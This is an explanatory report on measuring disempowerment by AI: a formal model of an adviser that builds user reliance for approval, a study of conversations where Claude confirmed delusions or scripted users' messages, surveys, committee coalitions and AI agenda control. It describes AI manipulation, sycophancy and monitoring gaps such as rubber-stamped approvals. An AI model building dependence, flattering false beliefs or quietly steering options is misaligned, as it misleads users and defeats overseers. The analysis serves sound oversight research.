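Whether an adviser would try to increase reliance depends on what it gains by doing so. Oberman considers an adviser that is rewarded for users' approval and can send either the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1. But users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so each unit of e adds one unit of approval in every later round.

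In the main example, a reliance-building message adds 0.01 to e when e is zero, reliance does not fade during a session, and each round counts for 95% as much as the one before. Sent in the first round of a fifteen-round session, the message brings extra approval in the fourteen later rounds, for a discounted total of 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending it. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, which exceeds that loss. If reliance returns to zero between sessions, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones.

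The harm in a sixteen-round session is tiny, because only one such message benefits the adviser and it moves e by 0.01. The effect becomes serious in long relationships. With the same settings and no resets, the adviser would, according to the formula, build reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour follows its advice.

A single check at deployment would miss this. On the first day, e is zero, so the adviser can do no damage. A rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than e would not help either. A message can affect only the share of behaviour that follows advice, so every message passes. Some reliance-building messages may even recommend what the person was going to do anyway. The adviser's reward is the same in both cases, and only the session length differs. Oberman proves that if one ignores how long the relationship lasts, the initial level of reliance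 implies no limit on the eventual loss short of losing everything.

Someone monitoring an adviser therefore needs to measure reliance repeatedly and record how long people use the system and how much it remembers. Capping e from outside would limit how much people's guarantee can fall, and short enough sessions remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither undoes a bad result the advice has already caused.

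### What the model assumes

The claim that more reliance means less guaranteed power depends on what Oberman calls the echo condition, which requires that the adviser be able to recommend anything the person could have done alone. Without this condition, more reliance can leave the adviser worse off, as when it can recommend only the easy task but earns approval when people do the hard one. The condition is realistic for a chatbot that can write almost any text, but it might fail for a bid-scoring tool with a short list of possible outputs.

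The model also assumes that when people don't follow the advice, they act as if they had not read it. Real people often use advice without following it. A driver told to turn left may guess there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who use advice this way can guarantee themselves at least as much as people in the model can, so the model may overstate their loss of power. Oberman leaves open whether their power always falls as reliance grows.

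Finally, the person's goals never change. If an adviser persuaded someone to prefer the easy task, the damage would not show up in the model, because results are always measured against the original goals and every loss is attributed to reliance. Unassisted skill also stays fixed, although people who stop doing a task usually get worse at it. Oberman describes the reliance equation as a caricature and chose the values of h and d to illustrate the mathematics, so the fifteen-round threshold can't be taken as a safe session length for real chatbots.

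### Choosing between the measures

| Quantity | What one has to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | Which goals to average over, and the best possible plan for each | Whether a good result comes from control or luck |
| Empowerment | How actions affect what people later observe | Whether the available choices matter to anyone |
| Individual power in Heitzig and Potham | A list of possible goals, and how people would behave if they held each one | Dependence on an AI system that keeps helping |
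| Guaranteed value in Oberman | The person's goals, their reliance, and how well they would do alone | Changes in goals and fading skills |

Guaranteed value comes closest to measuring whether people could take decisions back, which makes it useful for detecting disempowerment. Individual power is better suited to cases where nobody knows what people will want in ten years. Empowerment is the easiest to defend as neutral, but the switchboard example is a strong reason not to use it alone. All four measures describe someone acting within an environment. In a council, power also depends on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision.

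The choice of measure matters even without contrived examples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and all controls worked as labelled. They compared empowerment with goal revelation (how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens). The same state scored highest on both measures in only 57.8% of environments.

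Most of these quantities require a model of the whole situation, which nobody has for a real city. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something that one can estimate from records of people using a system. It needs the rate P at which people get what they were after, and the average number K of the N possible goals that each interaction satisfies, wanted or not. Chance alone would satisfy a given goal at a rate of K/N. Goal revelation is then at least:

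P log₂[P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

With eight possible goals and one satisfied per interaction, a 90% success rate guarantees 2.25 bits out of a possible 3, and a 50% rate guarantees 0.6. Even a success rate of zero gives a small positive figure, because a result that is reliably wrong still gives some information about what people wanted. Anyone using the formula should therefore report the success rate along with the result. They would also have to find out what people were trying to do, which logs do not always record.

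### Does chosen delegation count as a loss?

A loss is relative to a baseline, and different baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose the city's purchasing office got 60 points of value for its budget before the handover and gets 80 now with agents. If the city switched the agents off today, its three remaining staff would manage 30. If the agents worked against the city, it could be sure of only 10. The city is 20 points better off than before, but its ability to cope alone has halved and the value it can guarantee has fallen by 50 points.

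Oberman uses the person's unassisted performance at the start as a permanent baseline. The overall loss combines how far the situation has already worsened with how much of the remaining guarantee has gone, minus a credit for help the adviser actually gives. With a kind adviser that always recommends the hard task, the credit cancels the lost guarantee and the overall loss is zero. The guarantee is still only 1 − e, because the person could not fully resist the adviser if it stopped being kind.

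Whether that person has lost anything is a question for political philosophy. Oberman follows Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) treats people as unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. The usual example is a slave who gets everything he asks for, but only as long as his kind master is willing. By this standard, the city lost power when it became unable to resist its agents, and their good service since then does not restore it.

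One could reply that this makes almost any useful dependence a loss. People hand decisions to surgeons, pilots and accountants, and would object to being called disempowered. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. If the council chose to delegate to spend its time on schools, and would do so again, it may be using its power rather than losing it.

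Surgeons and pilots are a helpful comparison because their power has limits. Patients can refuse an operation, choose another surgeon, or sue afterwards. Delegation to AI agents looks similar if a city can end it without undue difficulty. If it can't, the council's past consent is weaker evidence, since it may have agreed to a trial and then come to depend on the agents. The council's current approval doesn't settle the question either, because the agents may have influenced what it wants. Researchers can look for such influence on individuals by studying conversations with AI assistants. Before the handover, a council could also write down which decisions it means to keep and what would make it withdraw.

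A broader reply is that relative disempowerment need not harm anyone. Aristocrats lost much of their share of power during the Industrial Revolution, but the economy was growing, so they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. Retired people today also live comfortably without working, because they have savings and the law protects them.

This reply is weakest in assuming that people would stay protected as pensioners are. Pensioners can vote, and the officials who enforce their property rights are people who expect to grow old themselves. If AI systems earned higher returns than humans could, the human share of wealth might keep shrinking, and legal rights give little protection if nobody has the power to enforce them. The reply shows that a relative decline in power is not always harmful, but it depends on people keeping some absolute power.

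It therefore makes sense to report separately what people get, what they could get alone and what they could guarantee, and to record whether they chose the arrangement and can still leave it. Combining these into one score would require choosing weights, and that choice would settle the dispute between Pettit and his critics, probably without anyone noticing. In the city's case, officials could estimate what it could get alone by switching the agents off for a week and seeing what its three remaining staff managed to buy.

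## Measuring loss of control in individual lives

Researchers who study individuals mostly rely on surveys and on records of conversations with AI systems. A city can switch off its agents for a week to find out what its staff could do alone, but nobody can run that test on millions of people at once. Conversation records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only the time a person spends talking to the AI. Surveys can cover the rest of a person's life, except for losses the person hasn't noticed.

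### What counts as disempowerment in a conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or the person might be short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment that turns out not to express their position.

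This definition concerns what happens to people, whereas the formal measures of power concern what people could bring about. The person who sent the wrong comment, for example, was still able to write a better one. Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't count people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Someone who hands every decision to an assistant that chooses exactly as they would is not situationally disempowered either, although in Oberman's reliance model they would have lost much of what they themselves could guarantee.

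A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential. This means features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment, whether or not it occurs. A doctor has this kind of potential over a patient because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but a good doctor can have it without disempowering the patient. The study covers three kinds of disempowerment potential, and the frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the results.

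| Kind of potential | Mild example | Severe example | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to it | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

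The researchers also looked for four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves: the user treats the AI as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, relies on it in daily life, or is vulnerable, for example because of a crisis.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The conversations were a random sample from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models did nearly all the reading, in three steps:

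1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as requests to fix code. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred.
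3. Opus described the behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster. The researchers could then study common patterns without reading private conversations.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales, 350 ratings in all. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because rating a severe case as moderate still counts as a success. In a separate check, the first step discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus would have found moderate or severe potential.

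A check of fifty conversations is too small to rule out a 1% error rate, which matters when the events being counted are rare. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the sample. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 1,100 of those 1,140 cases would be errors. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

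The results contain some visible errors. The authority scale was meant to find users who submit to the AI, for instance by calling it "Master", but the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations it flagged as moderate or severe was users who made the AI call *them* "Master".

### How often it happened

Severe potential was rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

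Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health, had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. An overall average therefore depends heavily on what people use the assistant for, so two companies with equally safe models could report very different rates.

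Reality distortion potential came mostly from Claude agreeing with beliefs that users already had, such as that their family or the government was watching them, and less often from Claude making things up. Action distortion potential usually came from Claude writing complete scripts for users. Some users returned dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic notes that these users asked for such help and rarely objected to what they got. They may have lost control, or they may have exercised it by delegating. The same question arises when a council chooses to use agents.

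The study found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. It found no cases of actual value judgment distortion. In some of the conversations with signs of reality distortion, users embraced a conspiracy theory and cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. A conversation counted as actual action distortion only if the user indicated that they had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. In one cluster of about fifty cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives, and later felt that the words were not their own.

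These figures amount to roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and one in fifty of those with the same potential for action distortion. The researchers consider the figures likely to be lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to reopen the conversation and say so. But misclassification could have made them too high, and the researchers checked this part of the method on only a handful of real examples.

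Conversations with more severe amplifying factors tended to have more disempowerment potential. This fits the idea that vulnerable or dependent people are at greater risk. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, so some of the association may come from how it rates emotional conversations.

### A rise with no known cause

To look for a trend, the researchers used over 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

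Sharma and colleagues considered several explanations for the increase. People increasingly discussed subjects where the potential for disempowerment is high, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise took months, and new models alone should have caused a more sudden change. Users may also have become more comfortable talking about their problems.

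People may also have changed which conversations they rated. Suppose 10,000 rated conversations include 500 with disempowerment potential and 3,000 complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates the complaints, the same 500 are now among 7,000, and their share rises from 5% to 7.1%. Something like this may have happened, since the share of positive ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later. The researchers name no cause because they can't separate these explanations with their data. Applying the same classifier to a random week of conversations every year would at least remove the effect of who chooses to give ratings.

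Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. One likely reason is that they received the verdict or script they had asked for and rated it before they had to live with the consequences. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of actual action distortion, but this is partly true by definition, because regret is one of the signs. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The study could not test how the same people would have rated a less directive answer, and some people may like being told what to do.

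User approval is therefore a poor indicator of whether people remain in control. It also affects how companies train AI, because they reward answers that preference models predict people will like. The researchers tested one such model on 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the reply it scored highest, from up to 32 options, did not greatly change the share of replies that were disempowering.

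One example from the study shows how hard it is to define a disempowering reply. A parent has turned off the television, and a three-year-old is having a tantrum. Two replies advise the parent to stick to the limit. The study's grader classed the more commanding reply as disempowering, and the preference model scored it higher. The grader did not class the other reply as disempowering, apparently because it added that the parent knows the child best and asked how things were going. This difference in wording probably doesn't change who decides. A company could improve its score by training its model to add such phrases, even if parents followed the advice just as often.

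### What transcripts leave out

The study covers one company's consumer chatbot during one week. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users, so their rates could be much higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis, although few outsiders have access to the necessary conversations.

The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could have missed people who no longer decide anything without asking an AI. Ten requests for advice on ten different days might each look harmless. A commenter on the forum thread *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* worries that good advice may gradually weaken people's habit of deciding for themselves, and asks why the study leaves out help with coding. Under the study's definition, a programmer who can no longer program has not necessarily been disempowered,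 but an employer deciding whether it could manage without AI would want to know about that loss of skill.

The most important omission is AI agents that act without talking to the people they affect. An agent may reject a caterer's bid or set a tenant's rent without exchanging a word with either of them. No transcript records these people's loss of influence, and some of them don't use AI at all, so researchers have to ask them about it.

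### Asking people what they can choose

Development economists have tried to measure empowerment for decades, mainly to find out whether aid projects give poor people and women more say over their lives. The World Bank paper *Measuring Empowerment in Practice* (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005) defines empowerment as the capacity to turn choices into the actions and outcomes one wants. This depends on what people have, such as money, education and confidence, and on the laws and customs around them. One of its examples is an Indian farmer who wanted a loan for an irrigation system. The investment made economic sense, but the farmer could not read, and the bank required twenty completed forms, all of the farmer's land as security and a lawyer to confirm ownership.

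Money and education are only indirect evidence of empowerment. To measure it directly, Alsop and Heinsohn propose asking whether a person has a choice, whether they use it and whether it brings the result they want. In their example of a mother in Benin who wants to send her daughter to school, the questions are whether a school is within reach, whether the mother decides to send her daughter and whether the daughter attends.

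The same questions would work for decisions by AI agents. Suppose an agent turns down a family's application for housing support. A survey could ask whether the family can appeal to someone with the authority to change the decision, whether they have appealed, and whether they got a proper review. If there is no appeal, the remedy is legal. If families can appeal but don't, they may not know they can, or they may not object to the decision. If they appeal and the official always confirms the agent's decision, the right to appeal has little practical effect.

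Alsop and Heinsohn also recommend measuring empowerment separately in people's dealings with the state, in markets, and in their family and community, because someone can have plenty of control in one and little in another. If an AI assistant helps a person negotiate a higher salary in the same year that an AI agent at the benefits office makes it harder to question a decision, an average of the two areas would hide both changes.

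### Counting how many people lose control, and how much

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index combines survey answers into a single number. Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues described it in *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (2013), after pilots in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda. *Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (2012), a briefing from the Oxford poverty research centre OPHI, lists the original five areas as production, resources, income, leadership and time. A later version for development projects uses ten equally weighted indicators, including control over the use of income, confidence in one's own abilities and membership of groups.

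IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, explains the method for this later version. For each indicator, the researchers set a minimum that counts as adequate. A person's disempowerment score is the share of indicators on which they fall short. Anyone who falls short on more than 20%, which means at least three of the ten, counts as disempowered. The index for the whole group is then:

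M₀ = H × A

The index multiplies H, the share of people who are disempowered, by A, their average score. Suppose 30 out of 100 people are disempowered and each of them lacks half of the items. The index is then 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If the same 30 people come to lack 80% of the items, H stays at 0.30, but the index rises to 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

In an example from IFPRI (2020), 67% of the women surveyed were disempowered, and those women lacked 49% of the items on average, which gives an index of 0.33. For men, the figures were 41% and 43%, and the index was 0.18.

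An index for AI would need different indicators. They might include whether people can get a human to review an automated decision, whether they know when an AI system has decided something about them, and whether they could do their main work without AI for a week. The method would also show which indicator contributes most to the index. If all 30 disempowered people lack access to human review, that indicator contributes 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 to the index of 0.15, or 20% of the total. This is twice the indicator's weight, which suggests that improving access to appeals would be a good first step.

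The 20% threshold can hide gradual change. Suppose the other 70 people lacked nothing at first, and each then loses two of the ten items. The index stays at 0.15 because none of them has crossed the threshold. If each loses one more, everyone counts as disempowered and the index jumps to 0.36, although two-thirds of the loss had already happened. The threshold makes sense for a programme meant to help the worst-off, but anyone monitoring a slow decline should also report the share of all people who lack each item.

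Interviewers for the agricultural index also question men and women from the same households, so researchers can compare a woman with the man she lives with and not only with an average man (IFPRI, *WEAI Instructional Guide*, 2024). A survey on AI agents could similarly pair tenants with their landlords, or warehouse workers with the managers who set the agents' targets. If managers gained control while their workers lost it, the company-wide average might not change.

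### Questionnaires about AI dependence

Existing surveys on AI mostly ask users how dependent they feel. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) tested one such survey, the LLM-D12, with 387 adults in Turkey. Its twelve items, rated on a six-point scale, are split evenly between emotional dependence and practical dependence, such as relying on a chatbot for memory and decisions.

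Dependence scales are useful, but a person can depend on AI without losing control. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand AI dependence, participants often described it as frequent or habitual use. One felt dependent because they regularly used AI for information, writing, decisions and planning. That person may still choose freely, while someone who asks a chatbot only one question a year may hand over a much more important decision, such as whether to leave a marriage. A review of existing scales, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), recommends measuring reliance, trust and dependency separately. It notes that a trust score alone can't show whether someone's judgment is good, because that depends on whether their trust responds to evidence and whether they take more care when more is at stake.

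### When people have accepted the loss

Surveys measure control poorly when people have adjusted to having little of it. Alsop and Heinsohn cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that tradition or intimidation can distort what people want, and the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people with less power may come to see an unequal order as legitimate. A woman who has never expected to control her income may tell an interviewer that she has all the say she wants. *A Practical Guide to Measuring Women's and Girls' Empowerment in Impact Evaluations* (2018), by J-PAL, a network that runs trials of development policies, adds that researchers can rarely observe decisions directly, so they often have little to check her answer against.

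AI could make this problem worse, because people often feel more capable when they use it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Most of the team worked at Google or the research firm Gemic. Participants commonly said AI had given them more control over their lives. One business owner was relying on a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation when the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

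Her estimate might be right. She also credited the chatbot with helping her leave a religious cult, which would be a large gain in control by almost any standard. But the study didn't independently measure what participants could do, and Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not bring material benefits or lasting abilities. Some participants had doubts too. One man, excited about his improved data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Participants also reported fewer gains in dealing with large institutions than in finishing tasks or organising their thoughts, and they rarely felt they could influence how AI would affect society.

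A survey that asks only how much control people feel they have could show an improvement while their influence falls. It could also overstate the loss, because people who have read alarming articles about AI may report a loss of control that they would not otherwise have noticed.

General questions about confidence may also be too broad to pick up the effects of AI. In an experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), people used either a personalised or an ordinary chatbot over several sessions. At session five, both groups reported about the same confidence in their own abilities. This is some evidence against a large effect of personalisation, but it doesn't show that chatbots leave confidence unchanged, because both groups used one.

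Questions about specific events are harder to answer with a general feeling. An interviewer can ask when someone last disagreed with an AI system's decision, what they did about it and what happened next. Researchers can check some of the answers, for example by phoning the appeals office to see whether anyone picks up. They could also ask people to predict how well they would do a short task without AI, such as comparing two phone contracts, and then test the prediction.

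### Following the same people over time

Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether AI reduced people's control or whether people with little control turned to AI. Suppose heavy users of agents score 0.4 on a disempowerment index and everyone else scores 0.2. If the heavy users already scored 0.4 before they had agents, the agents did not create the gap. This is plausible because Beacock and colleagues found that people with unpredictable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains in control.

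A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can show which of two changes came first. In each of three waves, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) measured the same people's AI dependence and how often they used AI. But it measured problematic use and social connectedness only in the last wave, so it can't show how those two changed. A panel on disempowerment should include its main questions from the first wave, ideally before most participants have agents.

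Linking the answers to usage records would also help, because people may not remember how much they delegate. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of users. For agents, the records should include which decisions people delegated, how often they rejected a proposal, and whether the agent acted before they saw it. Participants would have to consent, and those who agree may be unusually comfortable with AI. The panel would also need people who don't use agents but are affected by the decisions of other people's agents. The most disempowered people may be especially hard to keep in the panel, and if they drop out, average control will appear to rise.

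Linked records could also reveal losses that people have stopped noticing. Suppose a woman says every year that she controls her own finances, but her records show that she rejected one in ten of her agent's proposals in the first year and none in the third. As with a council's override rate, the drop alone doesn't show whether she has stopped paying attention. An interviewer could find out by showing her several mock proposals, including one that conflicts with goals she described earlier, and seeing whether she rejects that one.

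## Measuring who decides inside institutions

Groups such as councils, boards and courts are responsible for many decisions that affect people. To measure human control over these decisions, researchers have to identify whose agreement settles them and who chooses the options. Moon and Boudreaux model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Their model is most useful for showing what an institution's rules allow. To find out whether officials still use the power those rules give them, researchers have to test how officials review AI agents' proposals.

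### Groups that can settle a decision

The model is about decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer option x to option y, the institution prefers x to y, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a nine-member council that decides by majority, every group of five is a minimal decisive coalition.

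Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement.** Fewer people take part in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems gain decision-making power and join the groups that decide.
- **AI agenda control.** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

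### A committee of five

Suppose five people award the imaginary city's largest contracts by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If the city gives two of the seats to AI agents, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of humans. Six contain two humans and one agent, and three contain one human and both agents.

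| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Entirely human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three humans and two agents | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Three humans only | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| One human official | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five humans choosing from an agent's shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 |

With two agents on the committee, humans hold 60% of the seats, but only 10% of the minimal coalitions are entirely human. The 10% figure overstates how much power humans have lost, because the agents can't decide anything without a human either. Reporting the number of all-agent coalitions as well would help, since it stays at zero until agents get a third seat.

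These counts ignore how members tend to vote. If all five voted by independent coin tosses, each would be on the winning side 69% of the time. But two agents running on the same model might always agree. They would then win 88% of the time, and each human would win 62.5% of the time, because the humans could outvote the agents only if all three voted together. An institution with agents on its committees should therefore record how often those agents vote alike.

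Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state of the loss of agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A committee that decides by majority vote is far from this, because a member who loses one vote can find different allies for the next. A mayor who decides everything alone fits the description even if no AI is involved, so distinguishing rule by machines from rule by one person requires checking who is in the coalition.

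The end state resembles a result in social choice theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that if a voting rule always ranks three or more options consistently and meets a few other reasonable conditions, one member must be a dictator. One proof uses a structure called an ultrafilter, and *Fuzzy Arrovian Theorems when preferences are complete* (2021) shows that decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter in a version of Arrow's setting, so the overlap between any two of them is also decisive. In a finite group, taking one overlap after another eventually leaves a single member who decides everything.

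Majority voting prevents any one member from deciding alone. In a committee of five, members 1, 2 and 3 can win a vote, and so can members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3 can't win alone. But majorities can be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Whoever picks which two options go to a vote can then make any of the three win.

### Options that never reach the committee

Suppose the city gives all five seats back to humans but has an agent cut each list of twenty bids to two. All ten minimal coalitions are human again, and the seat counts are the same as before the city had agents. But the committee has lost much of its influence. Its empowerment falls from 4.3 bits, for a free choice among twenty bids, to 1 bit, for a choice between two.

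How much this matters depends on how the agent chooses. If it always shortlists the committee's two favourites, the same bid wins as before. If it chooses at random, the committee's favourite reaches the shortlist one time in ten. The agent can also make a particular bid win by pairing it with one the committee likes less. This works for any bid except the one the committee ranks last, even if the committee's preferences are consistent.

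The committee can't tell these agents apart by looking at its shortlists. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible because people never learn about the options AI excluded. Human clerks and advisers have always had some of this power, so the fair comparison is with the shortlists staff would have drawn up.

Something like agenda control may already exist in armed forces and government. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that military systems that only make recommendations still narrow the options before a human sees them. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that officers keep formal authority, but how an AI system ranks and frames information partly determines what they decide. US civilian agencies use AI tools to sort public comments on proposed rules, according to the campaign group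 Revolving Door Project. An official who reads only the categories could miss an objection that fits none of them. These examples are reasons to look for agenda control, but they don't show how many decisions the AI systems changed.

The easiest way to start measuring who decides inside an institution is to ask its staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. One is a staff survey on whether AI generated the options they chose from in high-stakes decisions, and whether they adopted its recommendations without significant changes. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The answers also can't show whether the options AI left out were any good.

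The city could run an experiment to measure how often the agent excludes bids that the committee would have chosen. In a random sample of decisions, it could add one randomly chosen excluded bid to the shortlist, described in the same way as the others and not marked as restored. Suppose it does this 200 times and the committee picks the restored bid six times, or 3%. Because the agent excluded eighteen bids each time, an average of 18 × 0.03 = 0.54 excluded bids per decision would have beaten both bids on the shortlist. With only six such choices to go on, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2. Running the same test on shortlists made by staff would show whether the agent excludes more good bids than people do.

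These tests can't restore an option that nobody thought of. To find such options, committee members could occasionally write down what they want before seeing the agent's list. Boudreaux similarly lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything.

### What approval rates hide

Most of a city's decisions never go to a committee. An AI agent recommends something, an official approves it, and the official is recorded as having made the decision. For these decisions, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. These measures are easy to record but hard to interpret.

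Officials who check an agent's recommendations carefully can have the same override rate as officials who approve almost everything without looking, which is often called rubber-stamping. Suppose officials override 2% of recommendations. If 2.2% of the recommendations are wrong and officials catch 90% of those, about 2 bad recommendations in every 1,000 get through. If 20% are wrong and officials catch only 10% of those because they are rubber-stamping, 180 in every 1,000 get through.

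Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This could be reasonable, since most requests are probably for safe commands. But testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to a secondhand report by the software vendor Hyrax. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

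An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison, because it was arguing for letting its agent work with fewer interruptions. The result also concerns safety more than power, because blocking dangerous commands protects users without giving them more say over what the agent does.

Users seem to exercise control over Claude Code by reviewing its plans and interrupting its work. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users are more likely to let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. Counting only approvals of single steps would therefore miss much of the control people have.

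An override rate can rise as people lose control. Say officials review 1,000 awards and override 20 of them, or 2%. The city then lets agents make the 800 most routine awards alone, and officials override 18 of the remaining 200, or 9%. The rate has more than quadrupled, although officials now review only a fifth as many awards.

The scope of an agent's authority needs its own record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. But a single step might correct a spelling mistake or award a contract, so the number of steps doesn't show how much an agent may decide. Chan and colleagues suggest listing the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including no approval. A city could record the total value of the contracts at each level and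 compare the lists from year to year.

Time per decision is ambiguous too, because faster review can be more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases that a claimant can win because the other side never responded. They made fewer errors and took 24% to 34% less time with an AI assistant.

Review time is most informative when it is too short for anyone to have read the material. If a bid takes ten minutes to read, three officers working six hours each can read 108 bids a day. If agents submit 400 a day, the officers have at most 2.7 minutes per bid on average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. It points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, presupposes that reviewers can handle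 the volume.

An agent's accuracy doesn't show how much of its work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers cases they ought to reject, which is one way to tell a good system from rubber-stamping. Suppose the city plants errors in 50 recommendations and officials catch 15, or 30%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

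The catch rate makes the override rate easier to interpret. If officials override 2% of real recommendations, always for good reason, and catch 30% of real errors, then about 0.02 / 0.30 = 6.7% of recommendations are wrong and 70% of those get through. The test should also include correct recommendations, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error.

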